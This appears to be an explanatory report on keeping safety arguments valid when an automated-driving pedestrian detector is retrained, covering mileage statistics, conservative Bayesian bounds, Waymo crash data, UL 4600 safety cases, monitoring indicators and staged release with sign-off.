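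ISO is revising the standard. The project began in October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a notice from the German standards body DIN. ISO's project entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows that work on a first draft began in July 2026, so the 2022 edition remains in force for now. The new edition's published scope is the same as the old one's, and nothing in it suggests that ISO will add a fixed stopping point.

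## Showing that rare accidents have not become more likely

Part of a SOTIF risk estimate comes from miles driven with the old detector. After retraining the detector, the manufacturer has to find out whether serious accidents have become more frequent, and this takes a long time because they are so rare. An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). A new version can run for weeks without a death even if it is several times more dangerous than the last one, and by then the next version may have replaced it. Most of the public evidence on this problem concerns driverless taxis, whose operators know how far each car has driven.

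### What an accident-free record proves

Suppose the chance of a fatal accident is λ on every mile, and what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal accident is then:

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

The probability of driving n miles without an accident falls to 5% when the accident rate λ is about 3/n. A higher rate would make an accident-free record even less likely, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the rate. The same rule applies to any countable event. If nodule software has read 3,000 scans without a serious error, the 95% upper limit on its serious error rate is 1 in 1,000 scans.

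In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no more deadly than that, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. At the 2025 rate, it would have to drive about 272 million. The required distance rises as the death rate falls, so the rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, reported in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), would require 303 million miles.

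A single death raises the required distance from 272 million miles to about 431 million. Cars only modestly safer than human drivers need far more miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) repeats RAND's calculation for cars that are 20% safer. Those cars would need to drive about 5 billion miles, in which about 43 people would die.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, object that RAND's benchmark rate counts deaths, whereas a fleet counts how many of its vehicles were in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate includes one death, but both cars were in a fatal crash. The proper benchmark is therefore probably somewhat higher, and the required mileage somewhat lower, but still too high for a fleet that updates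 often to reach between updates.

### A fleet that updates every six weeks

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks covers 24 million miles with each version. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports driving slightly more than 4 million miles a week. If nobody dies in those 24 million miles, the upper limit on the version's death rate is 3 divided by 24 million, or 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about 11 times the US rate. A version twice as deadly as human drivers would have a 59% chance of finishing its six weeks without a death. To bring the upper limit down to the US rate, the operator would need 272 million miles on the same version. That would take 68 weeks, during which it had planned to release 11 more versions.

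Carmakers that sell to the public have far more miles of driving to draw on. A million cars that each drive 230 miles a week cover 24 million miles in less than a day. However, when the system in such a car misses a pedestrian, the driver often brakes in time to prevent an accident, and the carmaker may never hear about the accidents that do happen.

### Counting the miles of earlier versions

The obvious remedy is to add up the miles driven by successive versions. Under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, past use counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) suggests that this may be too strict, since a small change makes the old record less relevant but not worthless. Other regimes are less strict. Under French railway law, the test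 is whether a changed system is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and the FDA's 510(k) route relies on a similar comparison.

Miles driven by the old version count in full as evidence for the new one if the new version is certainly no worse, because any upper limit on the old accident rate then also holds for the new one. Salako and colleagues describe several arguments for such a claim. The strongest applies when engineers add an independent safety monitor that can only prevent accidents, so that the new system fails only in situations where the old one would have failed too. Retraining offers no such guarantee, because it can introduce failures in situations the old version handled. Even ordinary bug fixes sometimes make software less reliable, so Salako and colleagues would base confidence in a fix on how often similar fixes have done so.

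Zhao and colleagues also consider the argument that a simple, verified safety subsystem prevents most accidents, so the overall accident rate stays roughly constant while the learned component changes. They accept this only as a first approximation, because retraining also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch. The argument would fail if an update made the learned component miss more of the objects that the radar also misses, as in the earlier two-channel example.

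### Allowing for an update that may be worse

A manufacturer can rarely be certain that an update is no worse than the version it replaces, so it needs a way to give less weight to miles driven before the update. A group centered on City, University of London has developed one called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible accident rate, and revises it as evidence arrives. When there have been few or no accidents, the result depends heavily on the prior, which may contain assumptions that nobody can justify. In the conservative method, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the prior that gives the least favorable result while still fitting those beliefs.

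Zhao and colleagues apply the method to an old version A and a new version B. The assessor states three things:

- with confidence θ, A's fatality rate is at or below an ambitious engineering goal, ε;
- with confidence φ, B's rate is no higher than A's; and
- neither rate can be below some tiny value q, since a tire can always burst.

Suppose A has driven n_A miles and B has driven n_B miles, all without a death. As long as θ and φ add up to more than 1, the confidence that B's rate is at or below the required rate p is at least X / (X + Y + Z), where:

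X = (φ + θ − 1) × (1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B)

Y = (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^(n_A + n_B)

Z = (1 − φ) × (1 − q)^(n_A) × (1 − p)^(n_B)

In case X, both versions meet the goal. In case Y, both are only about as safe as the required rate demands, and accident-free miles driven by either version make this less plausible. In case Z, version A was almost perfect and version B is much worse. Accident-free miles driven by A do almost nothing to rule out Z, because an almost perfect A would have produced the same record.

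In Zhao and colleagues' main example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the goal is 100 times safer, and θ is 90%. A alone then needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, compared with RAND's 275 million. The table shows how many miles B needs after that. Zhao and colleagues give the values for 100%, 99% and 80% (around 170 million for 80%), and the others follow from the same formula.

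| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles B needs without a death | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 95% | 73 million | 18 weeks |
| 90% | 117 million | 29 weeks |
| 80% | 177 million | 44 weeks |

The illustrative fleet could therefore confirm an update within its six weeks only if the assessor was already about 99% sure that the update was no worse than the old version. More miles by the old version hardly help. At 80% confidence, quadrupling A's record to 276 million miles reduces the miles B needs only from 177 million to about 162 million, and beyond a certain point further miles by A increase the number B needs. This is because a longer perfect record makes it more believable that A was exceptionally good, and the assessor has allowed that B might not be as good.

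In the last three rows, B needs more miles than A did, even though A's record should help. This is because the assessor had a direct belief that A met the goal but only an indirect belief that B did. Salako and colleagues study cases where the assessor can justify the same belief about both versions. In some of them, φ makes no difference unless it exceeds θ.

The result in this example depends mostly on the 90% prior confidence that A meets the goal. Anyone who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles for A alone, well above RAND's figure. The 90% would have to rest on something such as a verified safety subsystem, and it is hard for any argument of that kind to justify so much confidence in a rate 100 times better than human drivers. The assessor also has to estimate φ. Tests on stored encounters and the history of earlier updates can inform the estimate, although passing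 a test is weaker evidence if earlier updates were often worse than the versions they replaced.

The theorem covers one change, and a fleet that updates every six weeks makes about nine a year. If each update has a 99% chance of being no worse than its predecessor, the chance that all nine are no worse could be as low as 91%. The manufacturer has to account for this accumulated doubt in each new assessment or compare the latest version directly with an old one with a long record.

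Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that using everything known about the old version as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. Changes may have turned a bad system, which tests would have exposed, into a mediocre one that usually passes them. In one of their examples, the worst-case failure probability after 100,000 successful uses is about 26 in a million, while using the old version's prior would give about 9 in a million.

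These calculations also assume that accidents are independent. Low sun affects a whole city at about the same time, so one weakness in a detector could cause several accidents in an evening. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests whose results may be related. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability that a system will run without failure, which is closer to what an approver wants to know about the next six weeks.

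A small chance of a very bad update can account for most of the expected risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of new airliner models, 90% of which have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, while the other 10% have one on every 100 flights on average. A passenger who knows nothing more about a new model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad models. A 1% chance that an update makes fatal accidents 100 times as frequent roughly doubles their expected rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes limiting this risk by starting on a small scale and expanding as safe operation accumulates.

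### Less serious crashes, near misses and disengagements

Manufacturers can get an answer sooner by counting more frequent events. Waymo publishes crash rates for 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026, alongside rates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes expected in 24 million miles |
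|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | Less than 1 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 7 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 16 |

If 16 injury crashes are expected in six weeks, that is long enough to detect a large increase in the rate. With no change in the rate, 24 or more crashes would occur in only about 4% of six-week periods. If an update doubled the rate, 24 or more would occur in over 90% of periods, and if it raised the rate by half, they would occur in about half.

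It is much less certain that injury crashes predict deaths. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, of which about three, or one in 61, caused a serious injury or death. Among human drivers the ratio is about one in 18, which would have predicted about ten serious crashes for Waymo. Using the human ratio overstates the danger in this case, but Waymo's ratio could change after an update, and it is very uncertain because it is based on only three serious crashes.

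The ratio can change because the mix of crashes changes. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types directly, which needs no mileage data but cannot show whether crashes have become more frequent overall. Suppose an update halved Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes and doubled its seven pedestrian ones. Total injury crashes would fall by about 20%, even though the cars had become more dangerous to pedestrians. A manufacturer should therefore track the types of crash that are most likely to kill, even though each type has fewer crashes to count than the total.

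Very minor collisions are an even weaker guide to the risk of serious injuries. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo had to report changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. An update that prevented parking scrapes would reduce the total number of collisions but might have no effect on serious injuries.

Insurance claims exclude many trivial contacts. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. One version in the illustrative fleet covers about as many miles, but people can take months to file claims, so the evidence would arrive after that version had been replaced.

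Disengagements, in which a test car hands control to its safety driver or the driver takes it, are even more frequent. Zhao and colleagues argue that using the disengagement rate to measure safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. Some drivers intervene unnecessarily, and some dangerous moments cause no disengagement because neither the car nor the driver notices them. As the software improves, drivers may pay less attention and intervene less often, even when they should. A company that regulators judge by its disengagement rate also has a reason to discourage interventions. The same problem would affect a carmaker that counted how often drivers braked before its emergency system did.

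A falling trend also doesn't prove that an update has left accidents no more likely, because a rate can fall over several years even though some of the updates made it worse. Zhao and colleagues had earlier used models to forecast disengagements from 51 months of Waymo data, and they consider such forecasts useful for planning tests. But a forecast cannot reflect a bad update until failures start to appear. Near misses are most valuable when engineers study them individually, since a single one can reveal a weakness that a manufacturer can fix before anyone is hurt.

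### What a large fleet's record covers

In the largest comparison of its kind, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer injury crashes. The company counts its own crashes from federally required reports, and it weights the human benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The benchmark is imperfect, partly because many minor crashes go unreported. Waymo adjusts for this only in its injury-crash figures.

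The 271.3 million miles are almost as many as RAND's method requires at the 2025 death rate. They do not settle the question, because the method also requires that no deaths occurred over those miles, and Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries.

Waymo reports its results by city and crash type but not by software version, so its headline figures pool every version it has used. The figures can describe past performance however the versions compare, but anyone who uses them to judge the current version has to assume that it is at least as safe as the average of all the earlier ones. The pooled rate is a poor test of that assumption. If a new version had serious crashes at five times the usual rate, it would have about 1.3 in its first 24 million miles, and the pooled record would still show about 93% fewer serious crashes than for human drivers.

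Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, acknowledge that an all-time record does not necessarily describe the current version. One alternative they discuss is to report each version separately, but a version may never drive far enough to give a reliable result, and researchers would need to agree on how large a change makes a new version. They also discuss counting only recent miles, in a rolling window, or counting all miles but giving recent ones more weight. Both methods reflect a bad update sooner, but they effectively leave fewer crashes to count. Whichever method they use, researchers should fix the window before seeing the results so that they can't pick the one that looks best.

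An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 through 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers, but a higher rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own data through June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both could be right, because the two studies count different crashes over different periods. The institute's data end in 2024, so they can't be used to measure the effect of any later update.

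Studies of emergency braking often lack mileage data. Scanlon and colleagues describe how some researchers estimate how much a car is driven from the number of times it is struck from behind, assuming that the braking system does not affect such crashes. This could mislead a carmaker comparing two versions of a pedestrian detector. If the new version causes more ghost braking, other drivers will hit the car from behind more often. The car will then seem to have been driven further, and its rate of pedestrian crashes will look lower than it is. The carmaker should use actual mileage, recorded separately for each version.

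Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, using a safety framework and a safety case rather than its crash record. It then checks this process against what happens on the road.

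## Keeping the safety case valid under UL 4600

A fleet's crash record usually comes too late to help decide whether to release an update, so the manufacturer has to argue beforehand that the new version is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, sets out what this argument, called a safety case, must cover. UL (2020), the standards body founded as Underwriters Laboratories, published the first edition in April 2020. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for safety cases, sensors and assessment. The third edition, published in March 2023, added autonomous trucks and defined one kind of safety performance indicator more precisely, according to UL's *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* (2023). The American National Standards Institute still listed it as the most recent edition in June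 2026.

### What the standard requires

Under UL 4600, a developer must write a complete safety case, with safety claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. UL explains that the developer must argue that it has combined analysis, simulation, track tests and road tests well enough "for the initial vehicle and each software update", so it needs to review the case whenever the software changes. The standard does not prescribe any particular sensor or a fixed number of test miles.

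Each clause of the standard comes with prompt elements, which are topics the developer has to consider. They range from mandatory to recommended, and include lightning strikes and black tire treads on fresh asphalt. A developer can exclude a difficult condition from the ODD, but then has to argue that the exclusion is acceptable. In the third edition's scope statement, UL (2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow. The developer still has to show that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane if snow falls unexpectedly, and that this will happen rarely enough.

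The scope also includes the effects of wrong, incomplete or biased training data. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* reports that, for perception, a draft of the first edition required evidence of at least the rates of missed and falsely detected objects. The draft set no maximum for either rate. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria and sets no acceptable level of risk.

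*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means. Acceptability also depends more on the vehicle's overall risk than on individual risks. The retrained detector in the SOTIF example improved overall but got worse in low sun. It might still satisfy such a safety case unless the case also set limits for each class of scenario.

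UL 4600 assumes that nobody supervises the driving, so emergency braking with a driver at the wheel is outside its scope. A carmaker can still use its method for the running example, but will need other guidance for any part of the argument that relies on the driver paying attention.

### Self-assessment, independent assessment and certification

Conformance requires both a self-assessment and an independent assessment, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) states. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, explains how they differ. In the self-assessment, experts on the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case. The independent assessor, who may work for the same company, mainly audits whether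 the case is complete and whether its claims can be traced to evidence.

A developer that conforms to UL 4600 does not receive a certificate and need not publish its safety case or announce that it conforms. Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020) that once the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". The developer can choose to get an outside firm's opinion. Anyone who hears that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 should ask who assessed it and which software version they assessed.

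### A small safety case

Suppose the carmaker's top claim is that the emergency braking system does not expose anyone to unreasonable risk within its ODD. The table shows five supporting subclaims and how retraining the detector affects each. A real safety case would be far longer.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Main assumption | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians stay within the limit for each scenario class | Tests on recorded encounters | The recordings resemble the roads where customers drive | Evidence is stale |
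| False detections occur in at most 0.1% of images | Tests with the check for unfamiliar images switched on | The check suits this detector | Evidence is stale |
| The core brakes fully when confidence passes 0.6 | Code review and fault tests | At a score of 0.6, the detector is right nine times in ten | Evidence is valid, but the assumption needs checking |
| Conditions outside the ODD do not create unacceptable risk | ODD analysis and tests in snow | Such conditions are as rare as expected | Analysis is valid, but the tests are stale |
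| The complete car brakes in time without causing other collisions | Track tests, simulation and a study of drivers | Drivers stay attentive | Most tests are stale, and the driver study needs review |

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the links between them. The links matter most after an update, because one piece of evidence often depends on several components.

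Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK, a simulated braking system, with and without a check for unfamiliar images. On the verification images, the detector alone had a false detection rate of 0.21%, about twice the permitted rate. Adding the check reduced this to 0.015%, but the check also rejected some real pedestrians, so the miss rate within 50 meters rose from 0.2% to 3.2%. Both final figures meet the requirements, but they describe the detector and the check working together, so both will be out of date if the manufacturer retrains either one.

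In the same tests, with the check switched on, SMIRK found 97% of all pedestrians but only 78% of those who were partly hidden. The team recorded this weakness in a log of known errors, which gives the engineers who retrain the detector a specific case to retest.

### One retraining, step by step

Suppose the carmaker rejects the update that did worse in low sun and retrains the detector with more low-sun images. The camera, braking core and ODD stay the same.

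The work starts with an impact analysis. The industrial standard IEC 61508, as quoted in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016), requires this analysis to determine which software modules a change affects and which earlier safety activities the developer must repeat. For a safety case, the developer must also check whether the evidence still supports the claims, whether the argument reflects any new requirements, and whether its logic still holds (Jaradat and Graydon, *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, 2014). In the example, the engineers follow every link from the detector and reach all five subclaims, although only the first two lose all their evidence.

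The engineers then mark the affected evidence as stale. They should keep the old results for comparison, but those results no longer support a claim about the new version. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats the rules for updating evidence as an open research problem, so the manufacturer has to write its own rules. It might decide that every result obtained with the old parameters becomes stale, but that tests of the braking core alone stay valid as long as the detector's output keeps the same meaning.

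Next, the team retests the detector, preferably on the computer used in the car, because engineers often compress a network to fit that computer, which can make it less accurate. In these tests, the new detector misses few pedestrians in low sun, but when it gives a score of 0.6, it is right only eight times in ten, not the nine assumed in the third subclaim. The unchanged core would therefore brake too readily.

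The team can raise the threshold or rescale the scores. Either change affects which detections trigger braking, so the team has to repeat the tests for missed pedestrians and false detections. Suppose it rescales the scores and the final version misses 25 of 500 pedestrians in low sun, or 5%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 7%, which is below the 8% limit. The other subclaims pass too, and the engineers add the new results and version number to the case.

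The safety case may also include a claim that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends such comparisons for systems that change often, supported by timestamped evidence that engineers can trace to earlier versions. The fixed limits should also stay in the case, because a series of comparisons with the previous version would allow bio-creep, in which small losses of safety accumulate over successive updates.

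An independent assessor now reviews the revised case, tracing claims to their supporting results and checking that each result belongs to the new version. SMIRK's published case contains a discrepancy that such a review could catch. The written requirement on repeated misses allows failures in 1% of five-frame sequences, but the table of results uses a limit of 3%. With the check for unfamiliar images switched on, SMIRK failed in 2.3% of sequences, which is within the table's limit but not the requirement's, yet Borg and colleagues concluded that it met all its requirements.

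After the assessor signs off, the manufacturer stores the case with the exact software version it describes and can decide how to release the update. The manufacturer must also confirm that its monitoring still suits the new detector. Clause 14.6.2 of UL 4600 requires developers to mitigate the risks of software updates, and one of its prompts requires them to consider updating their safety performance indicators as part of the impact analysis, according to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*.

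### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) compares a measurement with a threshold, and UL 4600 requires each one to be linked to a claim in the safety case. In a presentation on the standard, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) said that SPIs help determine whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the case are true, and whether field data look as expected.

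For example, one claim is that the new detector misses at most 8% of pedestrians in low sun. Each month, engineers label a random sample of 400 low-sun encounters recorded by cars in use. If the miss rate were exactly 8%, they would expect 32 misses, but chance could easily produce a few more, so the carmaker sets the alert threshold at 42 misses.

| True miss rate | Expected misses in 400 | Chance of an alert |
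|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | Almost none |
| 8% | 32 | 4% |
| 10% | 40 | About 40% |
| 12% | 48 | 84% |

If the engineers find 45 misses, the manufacturer has to treat the claim as false for that version. The top claim loses part of its support, and the manufacturer has to revise its risk estimate and look for the cause. It might find that a new windshield scatters light, in which case the assumption that the test recordings resemble customers' driving was wrong too. Ratiu and colleagues describe several responses, including correcting the safety case, adding indicators, changing the software or its training data, and restricting where or how fast the vehicles drive.

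The absence of an alert is much weaker evidence. If the true miss rate is 10%, the claim is false, but about 60% of monthly samples will produce no alert. A larger sample would help, as would pooling results from several months if the same version stays in use. UL 4600 requires developers to record which configuration each SPI measurement came from.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions with pedestrians. Leading indicators are meant to reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. For example, the carmaker could count how often the radar detects an object that the camera does not report. UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone. Leading indicators may need new thresholds after retraining. If the old detector normally disagreed with the radar 50 times per 1,000 miles and the new one does so 20 times, the old threshold of 60 would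 allow disagreements to triple before anyone noticed.

Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, list 11 reasons why safety performance indicators might fail, such as gaps in coverage, alerts that come too late, and breaches that nobody can explain. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves. Signs of trouble include a crash that no lower-level indicator predicted and a new breach before engineers have finished analyzing the last one. The second could easily happen with releases every few weeks. They have yet to test this proposal in practice.

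### ISO/TS 5083 and AMLAS

UL 4600 provides a way to judge a safety case but relatively little help with producing the evidence. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends using UL 4600 with ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers a single machine-learning component in more detail.

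| | UL 4600 | ISO/TS 5083 | AMLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The driverless vehicle, with its supporting infrastructure and processes | The automated driving system | One machine-learning component |
| Main content | Topics the safety case must cover, and how to assess it | Safety principles, risk criteria, layered testing and validation metrics | A six-stage process with templates for the argument |
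| After release | SPIs linked to claims | Monitoring in use, including cybersecurity | Deployment checks for each update, and monitoring |

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the six stages of AMLAS: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and one part of the argument. A manufacturer that retrains a detector to meet the same requirements can probably keep most of the work from the first two stages and repeat the other four. Paterson and colleagues state that the deployment stage applies to component updates as well as to the first release.

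Borg and colleagues used AMLAS for SMIRK, and other teams have applied it in medicine. One team wrote a safety case for software that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Once the software was in use, the team discovered that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed. A test that counted only correct diagnoses would have recorded this as a success. This led the team to re-examine its hazard analysis, which is done at the start of the process. Information from use can therefore reopen stages that retraining would leave unchanged.

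AMLAS does not establish that the whole product is safe, and Paterson and colleagues advise combining it with a system-level standard such as ISO 21448. Their open questions include how to design monitoring that keeps requirements and evidence valid throughout a component's life.

### Modular and automated safety cases

A manufacturer can write a separate safety case for the detector and insert it as a module in the case for the car. After retraining the detector, the manufacturer replaces that module and keeps the rest, as long as the new detector meets the same contract. This shortens reviews, but anything missing from the contract will also be missing from the safety case.

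Following all these links by hand takes time. *ACCESS* (2024) cites research finding that practitioners manage the impact of changes on their assurance cases mostly by hand, sometimes without any record of how evidence relates to claims. (An assurance case is like a safety case but may also cover other properties, such as security.) A team that takes two months to update its case this way can't keep up with a release every few weeks.

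Several groups are trying to automate the work of keeping a safety case valid. *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that generates assurance cases from established theories and checks that their arguments are sound. The Evidential Tool Bus runs verification tools, collects their results and rebuilds the assurance case after a change. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) reports preliminary experience using it on an industrial automated parking system.

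*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, reports that the tool already produces a timestamped assurance record for each patch. It rates the technology at 5 to 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning developers have tried it in realistic conditions but not yet proved it in everyday operation. People still have to review the assumptions behind a test, because such a tool can rerun the test and replace the result but cannot determine whether the test is still the right one.

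There is little evidence of how continuously updated safety cases perform over many releases. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a pattern of "continuous recertification" and gives SMIRK as its automotive example. But SMIRK is a simulated system, and Borg and colleagues published a safety case for only one version of it, suggesting that other researchers use it to study cases that change. A more useful study would follow a product through ten or more updates and report how long each revision of the safety case took and how many outdated claims reviewers found.

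### Criticisms and replies

People who write a safety case usually want to show that the product is safe, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is. Collecting evidence before developing the argument can make this confirmation bias worse. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2025) says that engineers who work in this order tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they have, and that confirmation bias has already led to serious incidents in aviation and elsewhere. Frequent retraining makes this more tempting, because engineers always have a standard set of tests ready to run and can reduce the argument to a statement that the detector passed them.

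Koopman describes the prompt elements as "Did you think of that?" questions, which make developers consider problems they might prefer to ignore. Developers also use SPIs to gather evidence against the claims once the vehicles are in use. Both help, but the prompts cover only problems somebody has already thought of, and the developer chooses most of the indicators. Ratiu and colleagues go further by writing down how each important claim could be false and then looking for evidence that it is. An assessor could ask developers to do the same after every retraining.

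A safety case can also become paperwork that engineers write after they have made their decisions. Loba and colleagues, who include engineers from vehicle companies, report that the car industry widely treats the case as something to finish at the end of development. They want engineers to develop the argument and the system together from the first design. They also cite a view that UL 4600 encourages this approach because developers can build the product around the safety case. Koopman answers the complaint that the standard is too long by saying that "you only have to do the stuff that matters". An auditor can check whether the paperwork came too late by comparing dates, since an impact analysis finished after an update's release cannot have influenced the decision to release it.

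Critics can also object that UL 4600 lets the developer choose its own assessor, who may be a colleague of the people who built the system. Koopman encourages developers to use an outside firm, but the standard does not require one. An employee knows the product well and can review an update quickly, but may find it hard to delay a release that managers want. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes a process for driverless trains that includes an independent safety assessment before release into operation. A carmaker that releases updates every few weeks could have an employee review each one and an outside firm audit a random sample, including some that the employee approved under time pressure.

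UL 4600 has no legal force by itself, and it does not cover legal questions or how much risk society should accept. A government can require a safety case, as the new UN rules for automated driving do. Even without such a law, a manufacturer has a reason to keep its safety case up to date. Loba and colleagues argue that a sound safety argument reduces the risk that a court will find a product defective. After an accident, lawyers can compare the safety case with the software in the car, and a safety case that still describes an earlier detector would be a poor defense.

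## Releasing an update, monitoring it and withdrawing it

Some faults will get past both the tests and the safety case, so a manufacturer should release a new version gradually and be ready to withdraw it.

### The release sequence

The first stage is usually silent running, often called shadow mode. The new pedestrian detector runs in customers' cars alongside the old one, but the braking core acts only on the old detector's output. When the two disagree, the car saves the footage for engineers to review. Unlike replay, this tests the new version on current roads and on the car's own computer, if that computer can run both networks at once. A hospital can similarly run new nodule software on each day's X-rays without showing radiologists the results.

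Silent running can estimate how often the new detector would brake unnecessarily, without putting anyone at risk. But it cannot show how drivers react or reveal pedestrians whom both versions miss. It may also miss faults that appear only when the new detector controls the brakes, so a limited release comes next. The table gives an illustrative plan for a fleet of a million cars.

| Stage | Cars that brake on the new detector's output | What it can reveal | When to stop |
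|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | None | Disagreements between the versions on current roads | The new version would often have braked for nothing |
| Limited release | 4,350 for one week | Faults in the complete car, and drivers' reactions | The 16th false braking |
| Wider release | 5%, then 25%, then all | Rarer faults, and faults specific to a region or season | A rate above the limit, or one serious event traced to the detector |

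The figures for the limited release assume that the old version brakes falsely once in 100,000 miles and that the carmaker wants to know whether the new one does so twice as often. Over a million miles, the carmaker would expect 10 false brakings if the rate is unchanged and 20 if it has doubled. If it stops the release at the 16th false braking, it will stop a version with an unchanged rate about 5% of the time and one with a doubled rate about 84% of the time. At 230 miles per car per week, 4,350 cars would cover a million miles in one week. It would take 620 cars seven weeks, by which time the next update might be ready.

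The carmaker can stop as soon as the count reaches 16, without waiting for the week to end. This adds no false alarms, because the count can only rise. If the rate had risen tenfold, the 16th false braking would come after about 160,000 miles, or just over a day. Releasing the update to all million cars at once would cause about 2,300 extra false brakings in the first week even if the rate had only doubled.

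These numbers depend on the starting rate and on what share of false brakings the carmaker learns about. If the old version brakes falsely once in a million miles, the test needs 43,500 cars for a week. If cars report only half their false brakings, the test needs twice the miles. False braking may also vary with the season, so the carmaker should compare cars running the new version with cars still running the old one in the same week and the same regions. Even then, the carmaker learns almost nothing about deaths from a million miles, because deaths are far too rare.

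### Who signs off

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, describe the company's procedure for approving a release and list twelve criteria. Some concern driving, such as predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules, and behavior near pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern whether the company has finished work such as its hazard analysis. The evidence combines tests of the new release with road data from earlier releases that Waymo considers still relevant.

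Approval passes through three levels:

1. Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the new release.
2. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation.
3. The Safety Board approves the targets in advance and makes the final decision.

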